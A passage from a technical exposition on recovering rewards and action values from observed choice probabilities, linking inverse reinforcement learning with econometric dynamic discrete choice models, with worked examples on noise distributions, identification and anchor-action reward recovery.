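*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) calls the equivalence a "folk theorem" and credits Ermon and colleagues with first noticing it in 2015. Because the inferred rewards are identical, an estimator developed in one field works in the other without modification. The equivalence is specific to this pair of assumptions, and other shocks correspond to bonuses other than entropy.

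### What choice data cannot settle

Both models assign the same probability to every possible record of states and actions, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. At least four explanations of the randomness are consistent with these data.

An agent that chooses a seemingly inferior action may have good reasons that the observer cannot see, as in Rust's model. It may also like variety for its own sake, which is the literal meaning of an entropy bonus. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why individuals would care about the entropy of a policy rather than only about the rewards it brings. Finally, the agent may make mistakes, and make fewer of them when they would lose it more reward. Gleave and Toyer interpret the entropy bonus this way, as a way to model a demonstrator's inferior actions as random errors.

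The fourth is that paying attention is costly. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider an agent that does not know what its options are worth but can study them before choosing. The agent decides which questions to ask and how many, and pays for the information it acquires. If the cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, the best strategy leads to a generalised softmax:

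$$\pi(a)=\frac{P(a)\exp\{u(a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_b P(b)\exp\{u(b)/\sigma\}}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the true payoff of an action and $\sigma$ is the payoff the agent gives up per unit of information. $P(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes $a$, averaged over the payoffs it considers possible, so it reflects the agent's beliefs before it gathers information. When the agent views the options as equivalent beforehand, the $P(a)$ are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary softmax, as McKay and Matejka found in a 2011 version of the paper.

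Prior beliefs can mislead an observer who uses the inversion. Applied to the generalised rule, it returns

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=u(a)-u(b)+\sigma\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose two options are equally good today, but the agent usually finds the first one better and takes it 80 per cent of the time on average. It will still take the first option with probability 0.8 today, so the inversion will give a value difference of $1.386\,\sigma$ when the true difference is zero. Agents tied to a reference policy follow a rule of the same form (a later section covers these agents).

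Matějka and McKay's model covers a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that in a sequential problem the agent would learn about its options as it went along, so the state would have to include the agent's current beliefs.

An observer may not be able to detect costly attention from choices alone. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove that, for a given set of prior beliefs, an inattentive agent can have the same choice probabilities as any model in which random shocks add to payoffs, if information costs take a suitable form. Because the result holds prior beliefs fixed, an experimenter could possibly test for costly attention by changing what the agent expects while leaving the true payoffs alone. In Matějka and McKay's model, the choice probabilities should then change, whereas an agent that already knows its payoffs and shocks has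 no reason to choose differently.

Other evidence can also help distinguish the two sources. If Rust had known which service bays were occupied each month, he could have checked whether this information made Zurcher's replacements easier to predict. An engineer can run a program many times on identical inputs, and any variation in its output cannot come from private information in those inputs.

The explanation matters for anyone who wants to judge whether the agent is doing well, or to overrule it. Take one of Zurcher's very old engines and assume a replacement probability of 7.5 per cent this month. Keeping it is better on average by about $2,000. Suppose the bus company orders him to keep it this month whatever he thinks:

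| Explanation of his replacements | Average effect of the order on the company |
|---|---|
| He knows things that the odometer does not show | Loses about $63 |
| He likes variety | Saves about $150 |
| He makes mistakes | Saves about $150 |

The first figure is $V(s)-Q(s,a)$ for keeping the engine, or $-\sigma\log 0.925$, which is the value of being free to act on private information. The second figure is the $2,000 multiplied by the probability of a replacement that, on those explanations, had no good reason. If Zurcher likes variety, he also loses $63 worth of satisfaction under the order, although this loss would not appear in the company's accounts.

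If attention takes effort, whether an order to keep the engine helps Zurcher depends on how often it applies. In a month when keeping the engine is better, the order prevents a possible error. But a standing order covering every situation he expects to face cannot make him better off by his own estimate. He could always have kept every engine without inspecting any, and he chose to inspect them because he expected that to be worth the effort. Making information easier to get, for example with a better diagnostic test, would help him more than an order.

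The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much an agent gains from more options. With the second identical pump, the log-sum formula raises the commuter's state value from 3.94 to 5.59 minutes. That gain is real if the second pump often has a separate advantage, such as a shorter queue. If the commuter's choices vary because of mistakes, most of the gain is an artefact of the formula.

### Softmax over ordinary action values

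A model can use a softmax rule without describing a soft-optimal agent. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, introduced such a model in 2007. The method updates a prior distribution over rewards using the expert's actions, so it needs the probability of each action under each trial reward. As Rawat and Rust explain, that probability is a softmax of the ordinary optimal action values $Q^*(s,a)$, in which the value of the next state is its largest action value. These are the values for an agent that will act perfectly from tomorrow on. The model therefore describes someone who errs today but plans as though they will make no more errors, the combination that Rust thought inconsistent.

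The difference in planning changes behaviour. Suppose the left road at a junction leads to the destination by a single route, the right road later splits into ten, and all eleven routes are equally good. With ordinary action values, the two roads have equal value, so the driver turns left half the time and takes each of the ten other routes 5 per cent of the time. Without discounting, a soft-optimal driver values the right road $\sigma\log 10$ more because it keeps more choices open, and takes each of the eleven routes with probability 1/11. Rawat and Rust describe the first pattern as a bias towards paths with fewer branches. Whether this bias is a fault depends on why drivers' choices vary, since drivers have a reason to turn right if they will later know which of the ten routes is clear, but not if they are just making mistakes.

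The inversion still works on such an agent. Its derivation uses only the softmax rule, so $\sigma\log[\pi(a \mid s)/\pi(b \mid s)]$ equals $Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)$. But the log-sum of $Q^*(s,a)$, which cancels in the derivation, is no longer the value of the state. It exceeds the true value, $\max_a Q^*(s,a)$, by $-\sigma$ times the log probability of the best action. For the commuter this excess is 0.94 minutes.

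An observer who uses the wrong state value will incorrectly separate immediate rewards from later ones. In the two-state example of the previous section, with $\sigma=1$, the excess is 0.223 in state 1 and 0.693 in state 2. Suppose one action leads to state 2 and another to state 1. Given the same action values, an observer who wrongly assumes the agent is soft-optimal will overestimate the future value of the first action by $0.470\,\beta$ relative to the second, and so underestimate its relative immediate reward by the same amount. The observer can't detect the error from the choice probabilities, because when the reward is unknown, either model can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability.

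### Entropy of choices and entropy of trajectories

Ziebart's 2008 and 2010 models are also similar, but they maximise different entropies. The 2008 model maximises the entropy of whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. The 2010 model maximises causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of the agent's choices, each taken given what the agent knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that, apart from the randomness of the starting state, trajectory entropy equals causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. If every action has a deterministic outcome, the transition entropy is zero and the two models coincide. Otherwise, maximising trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain outcomes just because they are uncertain.

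When outcomes are certain, the 2008 model makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward (taking $\sigma=1$). Gleave and Toyer use a small example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, to show that multiplying by the transition probabilities does not correctly extend this to random outcomes. An agent can take a safe road that always reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a reward of −100. The calculation, without discounting, is as follows.

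| Trajectory | Weight in the 2008 model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe road to the goal | $e^{1}$ | 2/3 |
| Shortcut to the goal | $\tfrac12 e^{1}$ | 1/3 |
| Shortcut to disaster | $\tfrac12 e^{-100}$ | Almost 0 |

No agent could behave this way, because half of all shortcuts end in disaster whatever the agent wants. The 2008 model treats bad luck as avoidable for a penalty of $\log 2$. In the causal-entropy model, the shortcut's value is its expected reward, −49.5, so the model predicts that the agent will almost never take it. If the shortcut's success were worth 2 instead of 1, the 2008 model would predict that the agent takes it 58% of the time, even though its expected reward would still be −49.

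This also causes a problem for an observer who wants to recover the reward. The 2008 model never puts the probability of the shortcut below one third, however terrible the disaster. If a careful driver takes the shortcut once in a thousand trips, no penalty for the disaster can explain that, so the fitted reward has to include something else, such as a dislike of the shortcut itself. That reward would give bad predictions if someone made the shortcut safe.

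The 2008 model caused few problems in its original use, predicting drivers' routes, because a driver's choice of turn determines the next road. Rawat and Rust report that it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in held-out data. An observer needs the causal version for Zurcher's buses because their mileage next month is uncertain.

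## Inversion under other kinds of noise and regularisation

The logarithm in the inversion formula comes from the softmax rule. If the shocks follow another distribution, or the agent gets a bonus other than entropy for randomising, the same choice frequencies imply different action values. An inverse usually still exists, but the observer has to know which distribution or bonus applies. The formulas below concern one state at a time, so they use $Q(a)$ and $\pi(a)$ without $s$.

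### Conditions for an inverse

Hotz and Miller assume that the shocks add to the payoffs and that, given the agent's history, they have a joint probability density. The shocks can be correlated across actions, and their distribution can change with the history. Proposition 1 of the paper states that at most one vector of value differences produces any given list of choice probabilities. The proof also requires that a small rise in one action's value reduce the probability of every other action. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, give the condition as a continuous density that is positive for every combination of shocks.

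Hotz and Miller first show that no two neighbouring sets of value differences give the same probabilities. They then use the mean value theorem to extend this to the whole space, but the printed step works only for two actions. If an action has the same probability at two points, the theorem guarantees a point between them where the probability's derivative along the line joining them is zero, but the proof requires the derivative to be zero in every direction.

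Norets and Takahashi argue that, for any number of actions, positive choice probabilities determine the values up to a common constant if the set of possible shocks is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose two sets of values, old and new, give the same positive probabilities but differ by more than a constant. The actions whose values rise most from old to new gain on all the others, so they are still chosen wherever they were chosen before. Because the set of shocks is connected, they are also chosen in some new cases. Their total probability must then be higher, which contradicts the assumption that the probabilities are the same.

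The inverse can fail when the range of possible shocks has a gap. Suppose shocks favour stopping for petrol by five to ten minutes on half of all evenings, and driving on by five to ten minutes on the other half. The commuter then stops half the time whether stopping is otherwise better by four minutes, worse by four minutes or anything in between.

Hotz and Miller did not show that every list of positive probabilities has values that produce it. A researcher who estimates the probabilities from a sample needs this, because otherwise the estimate might have no inverse. Norets and Takahashi settled the question:

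| Shocks | Probabilities that some finite action values produce |
|---|---|
| Have a joint density | Every list of positive probabilities, and possibly others |
| Have a joint density and are bounded | Every list, including those with zeros |
| Have a joint density and can take any values | Exactly the lists of positive probabilities |

When the shocks are bounded, an action whose value is far enough below another's is never chosen, so its choice probability is zero. If the shocks can take any values, each list of positive choice probabilities corresponds to exactly one set of value differences.

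### Two actions

With two actions, only the difference between the shocks matters. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that $\varepsilon(b)-\varepsilon(a)$ is at most $x$. The agent takes $a$ when this difference is no larger than the lead of $a$ in value, so

$$\pi(a)=F\big(Q(a)-Q(b)\big),\qquad Q(a)-Q(b)=F^{-1}\big(\pi(a)\big)$$

The difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of $1.814\,\sigma$, and its inverse is the log odds. If the shocks are normal, the model is a probit and the inverse is the inverse normal distribution function. The table gives the lead in standard deviations of the shock difference to make the distributions comparable. The last column is for a shock difference that is uniform over a fixed range.

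| $\pi(a)$ | Logit | Probit | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.224 | 0.253 | 0.346 |
| 0.8 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 1.039 |
| 0.96 | 1.752 | 1.751 | 1.593 |
| 0.99 | 2.533 | 2.326 | 1.697 |
| 0.999 | 3.808 | 3.090 | 1.729 |

With shocks of the same standard deviation, logit gives a smaller lead (difference in action values) than probit at moderate probabilities and a larger one above about 0.96, because the logistic distribution has fatter tails. At 0.999 the logit lead is 23 per cent larger, and the gap keeps growing as the probability approaches 1. An estimate of how bad the agent considers an action it almost never takes therefore depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The distribution hardly matters for Zurcher's very old engines, which have a replacement probability of 7.5 per cent. Normal shocks would raise the lead of keeping the engine from about $2,030 to $2,110.

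The spread of the shocks can also change from state to state. Hotz and colleagues give the example of a worker who chooses repeatedly between two jobs and learns from experience how well each one suits them. Payoffs are normally distributed, so the observer applies the inverse normal distribution function to the choice probability and multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the shock difference. That standard deviation falls as the worker's beliefs become more precise, so an 80 per cent chance of choosing the first job implies a smaller advantage in value late in a career than early on, even before discounting.

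### Choice probabilities as slopes

With more than two actions, a single function takes the place of $F$. It is the expected maximum, which economists call the surplus function:

$$W(Q)=E\max_a\,[Q(a)+\varepsilon(a)]$$

This is the state value $V(s)$, written as a function of the action values. Suppose $Q(a)$ rises by a tiny amount. The maximum rises by the same amount when $a$ wins and does not change otherwise, so on average it rises by that amount times $\pi(a)$. The choice probabilities are therefore the gradient of $W$:

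$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial Q(a)}=\pi(a)$$

Economists know this as the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2021), in *Duality in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use it to get the inverse. Because $W$ is convex, it has a partner called the convex conjugate:

$$W^*(p)=\max_Q\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a)-W(Q)\Big\}$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $Q(a)$ is zero, so $p(a)=\partial W/\partial Q(a)$. The maximising action values $Q$ therefore produce the probabilities $p$. A small change in $p(a)$ changes $W^*$ at the rate $Q(a)$, so the gradient of $W^*$ gives the action values, up to a constant common to all actions.

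For mean-zero Gumbel shocks, $W$ is the log-sum formula of the earlier sections, and its conjugate is $\sigma\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is minus $\sigma$ times the entropy. The derivative of the conjugate with respect to $p(a)$ is $\sigma\log p(a)+\sigma$. The constant $\sigma$ cancels in the difference between two actions $a$ and $b$, which leaves the familiar $\sigma\log p(a)-\sigma\log p(b)$.

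The relation also runs the other way:

$$W(Q)=\max_p\Big\{\sum_a p(a)\,Q(a)-W^*(p)\Big\}$$

This describes an agent that chooses its probabilities directly and receives a bonus of $-W^*(p)$. Every shock distribution that meets the conditions therefore has a matching bonus, such as entropy for the Gumbel shocks in the previous section. In their work on rational inattention, Fosgerau and colleagues call $-W^*$ a generalised entropy. The value of $-W^*(p)$ equals the average shock on the action the agent takes.

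They also show that the inverse always has the form

$$Q(a)-V=\sigma\log S_a(\pi)$$

where the distribution of the shocks determines the function $S_a$. For Gumbel shocks $S_a(\pi)$ is just $\pi(a)$, and the formula gives the soft advantage. If shocks are correlated across actions, $S_a$ can also depend on how often the agent takes the other actions.

### Actions that share their shocks

Nested logit, the simplest model with such correlation, groups similar actions into nests. Within a nest, the shocks have a correlation of $1-\lambda^2$, where the nest parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$, the shocks are independent and the model reduces to the softmax. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the actions in the nest come to share a single shock.

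The agent's choice within a nest $N$ is a softmax with temperature $\lambda\sigma$, and its choice between nests is a softmax with temperature $\sigma$. Inverting the two steps and adding the results gives, for an action $b$ in the nest,

$$Q(b)-V=\sigma\,[\lambda\log\pi(b)+(1-\lambda)\log\pi(N)]$$

where $\pi(N)$ is the total probability of the nest. Suppose the agent takes $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.3 each, and that $b$ and $c$ share a nest with $\lambda=0.5$. With $\sigma=1$:

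| | Plain logit | Nested logit |
|---|---|---|
| $Q(a)-V$ | log 0.4 = −0.916 | log 0.4 = −0.916 |
| $Q(b)-V$ | log 0.3 = −1.204 | 0.5 log 0.3 + 0.5 log 0.6 = −0.857 |
| $Q(b)-Q(a)$ | −0.288 | +0.059 |

Plain logit ranks $a$ above $b$, but nested logit ranks $b$ above $a$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.585. Noise that favours $b$ usually favours $c$ as well, so $c$ is often chosen when $b$ would otherwise have been chosen over $a$.

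The petrol station with two identical pumps has the same structure. A commuter stops on 73 evenings in 100, using each pump on 36.5 of them. On the other 27, the commuter drives on. At a temperature of three minutes, plain logit inversion gives each pump a value only 0.90 minutes above that of driving on. If the pumps share every shock, the difference is 2.98 minutes, the same as with one pump.

The choices among all three actions do not identify $\lambda$, because every value of $\lambda$ fits them exactly with its own set of action values. An experimenter could learn more about $\lambda$ by removing $c$ for a single decision. Under plain logit, the odds between $a$ and $b$ stay at 4 to 3, so the agent takes $b$ 43 per cent of the time. Under nested logit with $\lambda=0.5$, the agent takes $b$ 51 per cent of the time. The removal must be temporary, because removing $c$ permanently would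 also change the agent's future and therefore the action values.

### A quadratic bonus

Some bonuses lead an agent to give up poor actions altogether. Suppose it chooses probabilities $q(a)$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(a)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The second term penalises concentration on a few actions, with weight $\alpha$. Apart from a constant, it is a member of the Tsallis family of entropies. For every action that the agent uses, $Q(a)-\alpha\,\pi(a)$ must equal the same number $\eta$, which is again the Lagrange multiplier. The inversion is therefore linear:

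$$Q(a)-Q(b)=\alpha\,[\pi(a)-\pi(b)]$$

For an unused action $b$, the condition is only that $Q(b)$ is no greater than $\eta$. Compared with any action $a$ in use, this gives a bound:

$$Q(a)-Q(b)\ge\alpha\,\pi(a)$$

If the agent takes $a$ with probability 0.7, $b$ with 0.3 and $c$ never, then $a$ is better than $b$ by exactly $0.4\,\alpha$ and better than $c$ by at least $0.7\,\alpha$. The bound applies only if the true probability of $c$ is zero. An action can also be missing from a small sample by chance, which a later section covers.

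The two formulas disagree even about which differences are large. For the policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from an earlier section, they give:

| Comparison | Entropy bonus, in units of $\sigma$ | Quadratic bonus, in units of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.693 | 0.3 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 1.099 | 0.2 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 1.792 | 0.5 |

The step from $c$ to $b$ is larger than the step from $b$ to $a$ with an entropy bonus, but smaller with a quadratic bonus. The ratio of the two steps therefore depends on the kind of bonus, although it doesn't depend on the temperature, as an earlier section explained.

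With two actions, an agent with a quadratic bonus has the same choice probabilities as one whose shock difference is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. When the action values differ by at least $\alpha$, the agent always takes the better action, so from a probability of one we can infer only that the difference is at least $\alpha$.

### Computing the inverse

If three or more actions have correlated normal shocks, neither $W$ nor its inverse has a simple formula. Chiong and colleagues turn the inversion into a linear programme, which standard software can solve. They draw many shock vectors from the assumed distribution and assign each draw to an action. The share of draws assigned to each action must equal its choice probability. Among such assignments, the programme finds the one that maximises the total shock of the assigned actions.

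The software computes the action values, up to a common constant, as the dual variables of the constraints. If each action's value is added to its shock and each draw is assigned to the action with the largest sum, the draws split into the required shares.

For example, suppose there are two actions and five draws, the differences $\varepsilon(b)-\varepsilon(a)$ are −2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.5, and $\pi(a)=0.6$. Then $a$ is chosen in the three draws with the lowest differences. The lead of $a$ must be at least 0.1 for $a$ to be chosen in the third draw, and at most 0.6 for $b$ to be chosen in the fourth, so any lead from 0.1 to 0.6 fits. There is a range because the number of draws is finite. In larger problems, further linear programmes can compute such bounds.

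The ranges shrink quickly as the number of draws grows. Chiong and colleagues varied the number of draws from 100 to 1,000 in a test with three actions and correlated normal shocks. With 1,000 draws, most choice probabilities gave a single set of values, and the range for the rest was narrower than 0.01. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of draws and the amount of choice data grow.

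The linear programme has one variable for every pair of action and draw. With hundreds of thousands of draws, a computer may run out of memory, according to Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2021), in *Some Remarks on CCP-based Estimators of Dynamic Models*. Their alternative has only one variable per action:

$$\max_Q\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-e^{W(Q)}\Big\}$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\pi(a)=e^{W(Q)}\,\partial W/\partial Q(a)$. The probabilities and the derivatives of $W$ each sum to one over the actions, so summing this equation gives $e^{W(Q)}=1$, and $W(Q)=0$ at the solution. The solution is therefore each action's value minus the state value. For softmax choices with $\sigma=1$, this difference is $\log\pi(a)$.

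With Gumbel shocks, the average shock on the chosen action equals $V-Q(a)$, as the previous section showed, so simulating that average would be enough for the inversion. The 2021 paper shows that the equality also holds for nested logit and the rest of its family, but not in general, and gives a counterexample with two actions and normal shocks. This disproves a conjecture in a 2017 draft by Fosgerau and colleagues that the equality holds for all shocks.

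The error can be large. If two independent normal shocks have equal variances and their difference has a standard deviation of 1, then the correct lead at $\pi(a)=0.8$ is 0.842. The chosen action's shock averages 0.175 when the agent takes $a$ and 0.700 when it takes $b$, so the shortcut gives a lead of 0.525, the difference between these averages.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

Economic theory offers little guidance on how the shocks are distributed, as Chen (2017) points out in *Identification of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models with Nonparametric Distribution of Unobservables*. Norets and Takahashi show that any distribution with a density can produce any positive choice probabilities, given suitable action values. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities therefore rules out none of these distributions unless the observer restricts how action values vary across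 states.

Partial assumptions still narrow the range of possible leads. Suppose an agent with two actions takes $a$ with probability 0.8, and the shock difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Classical inequalities of the kind associated with Chebyshev and Gauss give these limits:

| Further assumption about the shock difference | Lead of $a$ over $b$ |
|---|---|
| None | −0.5 to 2 |
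| Symmetric | 0 to 1.58 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0 to 1.04 |
| Logistic | 0.764 |
| Normal | 0.842 |

In the first row, the agent may take the worse action four times out of five. For example, suppose stopping for petrol is half a minute worse than driving on. On nine evenings in ten, something makes stopping about a minute more attractive, and on the tenth something makes it about nine minutes less attractive. These shocks average zero, but the commuter still stops on nine evenings in ten. This cannot happen if the shocks are symmetric, because the action the agent takes more often must then be the better one.

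If the distribution is the same in every state, the observer can also rank the leads across states, since a higher probability means a larger lead. If it is also symmetric with a single peak, the lead behind a probability of 0.8 must be at least three times the lead behind a probability of 0.6. The ratio is 3 for the uniform distribution, 3.3 for the normal and 3.4 for the logistic. These comparisons fail if the spread of the shocks varies by state, as in the example of the worker with two jobs.

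With three or more actions, an action chosen more often has a higher value if swapping any two actions' shocks leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Suppose $Q(a)>Q(b)$. Swapping the two actions' shocks turns every combination in which $b$ is chosen into one in which $a$ is chosen, so $a$ must be chosen at least as often. Independent shocks with a common distribution satisfy this condition, whatever that distribution is. Nested logit doesn't, which is why the order could reverse in the example above.

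Choices between pairs of actions can recover the order of the actions' values even when shocks are correlated. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a class of models that includes nested logit and probit with correlated shocks. In these models, the choice between two options depends on the difference in their utilities divided by a measure of how dissimilar they are. The better option is chosen more than half the time, but how much more depends on similarity as well as the utility difference. In the nested example, the option with a utility lead of 0.3 is chosen with probability 65 per cent when the pair is $b$ and $c$, but only 57 per cent when it is $b$ and $a$.

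He and Natenzon prove that this class has a single testable implication, moderate transitivity. Roughly, if an agent usually picks $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$, the probability that it picks $x$ over $z$ must be at least the smaller of those two choice probabilities. An experimenter can check this without knowing the distribution of the shocks.

To recover the size of a lead without assuming a distribution, the observer needs something that shifts the values by a known amount. Economists call the required assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes a variable from part of the decision. Suppose the observer also records the length of the queue at the petrol station each evening. Each minute of queueing makes stopping one minute worse tonight, but doesn't affect tomorrow's fuel or queue. The observer can then compare evenings that differ only in the immediate value of stopping.

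On a quarter tank, the commuter stops on 73 evenings in 100 when there is no queue, on 50 when the queue takes three minutes and on 27 when it takes six. If the shocks are equally likely to favour either action, the two actions are equally good when the commuter stops half the time, which happens when the queue takes three minutes. Stopping must therefore be three minutes better when there is no queue. This calculation gives the difference in minutes without assuming a softmax or a temperature.

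The observer can trace out $F$ from the full range of queues and then apply it at other fuel levels, provided the shocks have the same distribution there. If the commuter stops on 27 evenings in 100 with a half-full tank and no queue, driving on must be three minutes better than stopping at that fuel level.

Chen proves a general version for sequential problems, including those with more than two actions. The observer must know the discount factor and the form of one action's immediate payoff. The observed variables must include continuous, action-specific ones that vary enough, and their movements over time must satisfy an independence condition that the observer can test with the data.

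If the queue never takes more than two minutes, the commuter still stops on 58 evenings in 100 when the queue is longest, so the observer learns only that the lead is more than two minutes. When all the observed variables are discrete, the distribution remains partly unknown. According to Chen, Norets and Tang showed in 2014 that the data then determine only a range of possible rewards and a range of predictions about behaviour under changed conditions.

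The price of Zurcher's replacement engines would have been harder to use than the queue, even if it had varied more. A high price one month probably means a high price the next, so it changes the value of waiting as well as the cost of replacing the engine now.

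## From value differences to rewards

Suppose an observer knows a soft-optimal agent's policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor exactly. Rewards and values are measured in units of the temperature $\sigma$, so $\sigma = 1$. The inversion then gives the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, but infinitely many reward functions are consistent with these differences. To choose among them, the observer needs information or an assumption from outside the choice data.

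### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Let $\Phi(s)$ be any number attached to state $s$. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

This change to the reward adds $\Phi(s)$ in each state and subtracts the discounted expected value of $\Phi$ in the next state, given the agent's action. In the expected discounted sum of rewards, the added terms all cancel except $\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

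Kang proves that shaping leaves the policy unchanged by guessing the new action values and checking them. The guess is $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. Adding $\Phi(s')$ to every action value in state $s'$ raises the value of that state by $\Phi(s')$, so the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,[V(s')+\Phi(s')]=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$$

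This equals the guess, and since the Bellman equation has only one solution, the guess is correct. All the action values in a state rise by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change.

The converse also holds: if two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same policy, one is a shaped version of the other. For both agents, $Q_i(s,a)=V_i(s)+\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $Q_2(s,a)-Q_1(s,a)$ equals $V_2(s)-V_1(s)$ for every action. Call this difference $\Phi(s)$. Each reward is the action value minus the discounted value of what follows, so

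$$r_2(s,a)-r_1(s,a)=\Phi(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

Kang credits the converse to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved a matching result for agents with an entropy bonus. In their version, the observer picks any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its state value:

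$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a \mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

An observer who knew the state values could therefore calculate the reward, but the policy does not constrain those values. These $|S|$ free numbers $v(s)$ are the levels that the inversion left undetermined.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 for agents that always take the best action. Cao and colleagues point out that shaping doesn't account for all the rewards that fit such an agent, because its behaviour changes only when a different action becomes the best.

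### The log-policy reward

The simplest choice in Cao and colleagues' formula is $v(s)=0$ in every state, which gives $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a \mid s)$. To check that this reward fits, suppose all future states are worth zero. Each action's value is then its log probability. The current state's value is the log of the sum of the exponentials of these action values. Those exponentials are the choice probabilities, which add up to one, so the current state is worth $\log 1 = 0$, as assumed.

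This calculation works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and for any transition probabilities and discount factor. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, call the resulting reward a trivial solution. Since such a reward always exists, a perfect fit to the observed choices is no evidence that a reward is correct.

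This reward gives every state a value of zero, so it predicts that the agent's behaviour will not change when its actions start leading to different states. For Zurcher, it would predict that the replacement rate at each mileage stays the same even if new engines lasted only a month.

The discount factor poses a similar problem, because for any $\beta$ some reward fits the policy. This helps explain why the forward-looking model of Zurcher lost some of its advantage as Rust made the cost function more general. If the cost can take any value at each mileage, a discount factor of zero can fit as well as 0.9999. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers often assume they know $\beta$, although Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that certain restrictions on rewards allow it to be determined from the data.

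The observer also needs to know the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities. Economists usually assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities. When the reward is known, an observer can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) set the reward at 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. Anderson and colleagues then used the players' choices of serve direction to infer how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

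### Recovering rewards from an anchor action

The usual solution in econometrics is to assume that the reward of one action, the anchor action, is known in every state. Suppose $r(s,a_0)=0$. Kang recovers the other rewards in three steps.

The first step is to find the state values. The soft advantage gives $Q(s,a_0)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_0 \mid s)$. Since the anchor has no immediate reward, $Q(s,a_0)$ is also the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal gives

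$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0 \mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

This is one linear equation per state, and the equations have a single solution because $\beta$ is below 1. If the anchor's reward is known but not zero, the observer adds it to the right-hand side.

The second step is to calculate the action values, $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a \mid s)$. The third is to subtract the future:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

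$V(s)$ is the discounted total an agent would collect if it started in $s$, took the anchor action forever, and received $-\log\pi(a_0 \mid s')$ in each state $s'$ it passed through. If the anchor ends the decision problem, as sterilisation does for the couples in Hotz and Miller's study, the sum has only one such term.

In the earlier two-state example, the agent takes $a_1$ with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. Now let $\beta=0.9$, and suppose that from either state $a_0$ leads to state 2 and $a_1$ leads to state 1. With $a_0$ as the anchor, the equations are

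$$V(2)=0.693+0.9\,V(2),\qquad V(1)=1.609+0.9\,V(2)$$

The solution is $V(2)=6.931$ and $V(1)=7.848$. In state 1, the action value of $a_1$ is $7.848-0.223=7.625$. Subtracting the discounted value of returning to state 1, $0.9\times7.848=7.063$, leaves a reward of 0.562. In state 2, the action value of $a_1$ is 6.238, so the same calculation gives a reward of $6.238-7.063=-0.825$.

The observer could have chosen $a_1$ as the anchor instead. The table gives both sets of rewards, together with the log-policy reward.

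| Assumption | $r(1,a_0)$ | $r(1,a_1)$ | $r(2,a_0)$ | $r(2,a_1)$ | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ pays zero | 0 | 0.562 | 0 | −0.825 | 7.848 | 6.931 |
| $a_1$ pays zero | −1.809 | 0 | −0.423 | 0 | 2.231 | 2.701 |
| Every state is worth zero | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |

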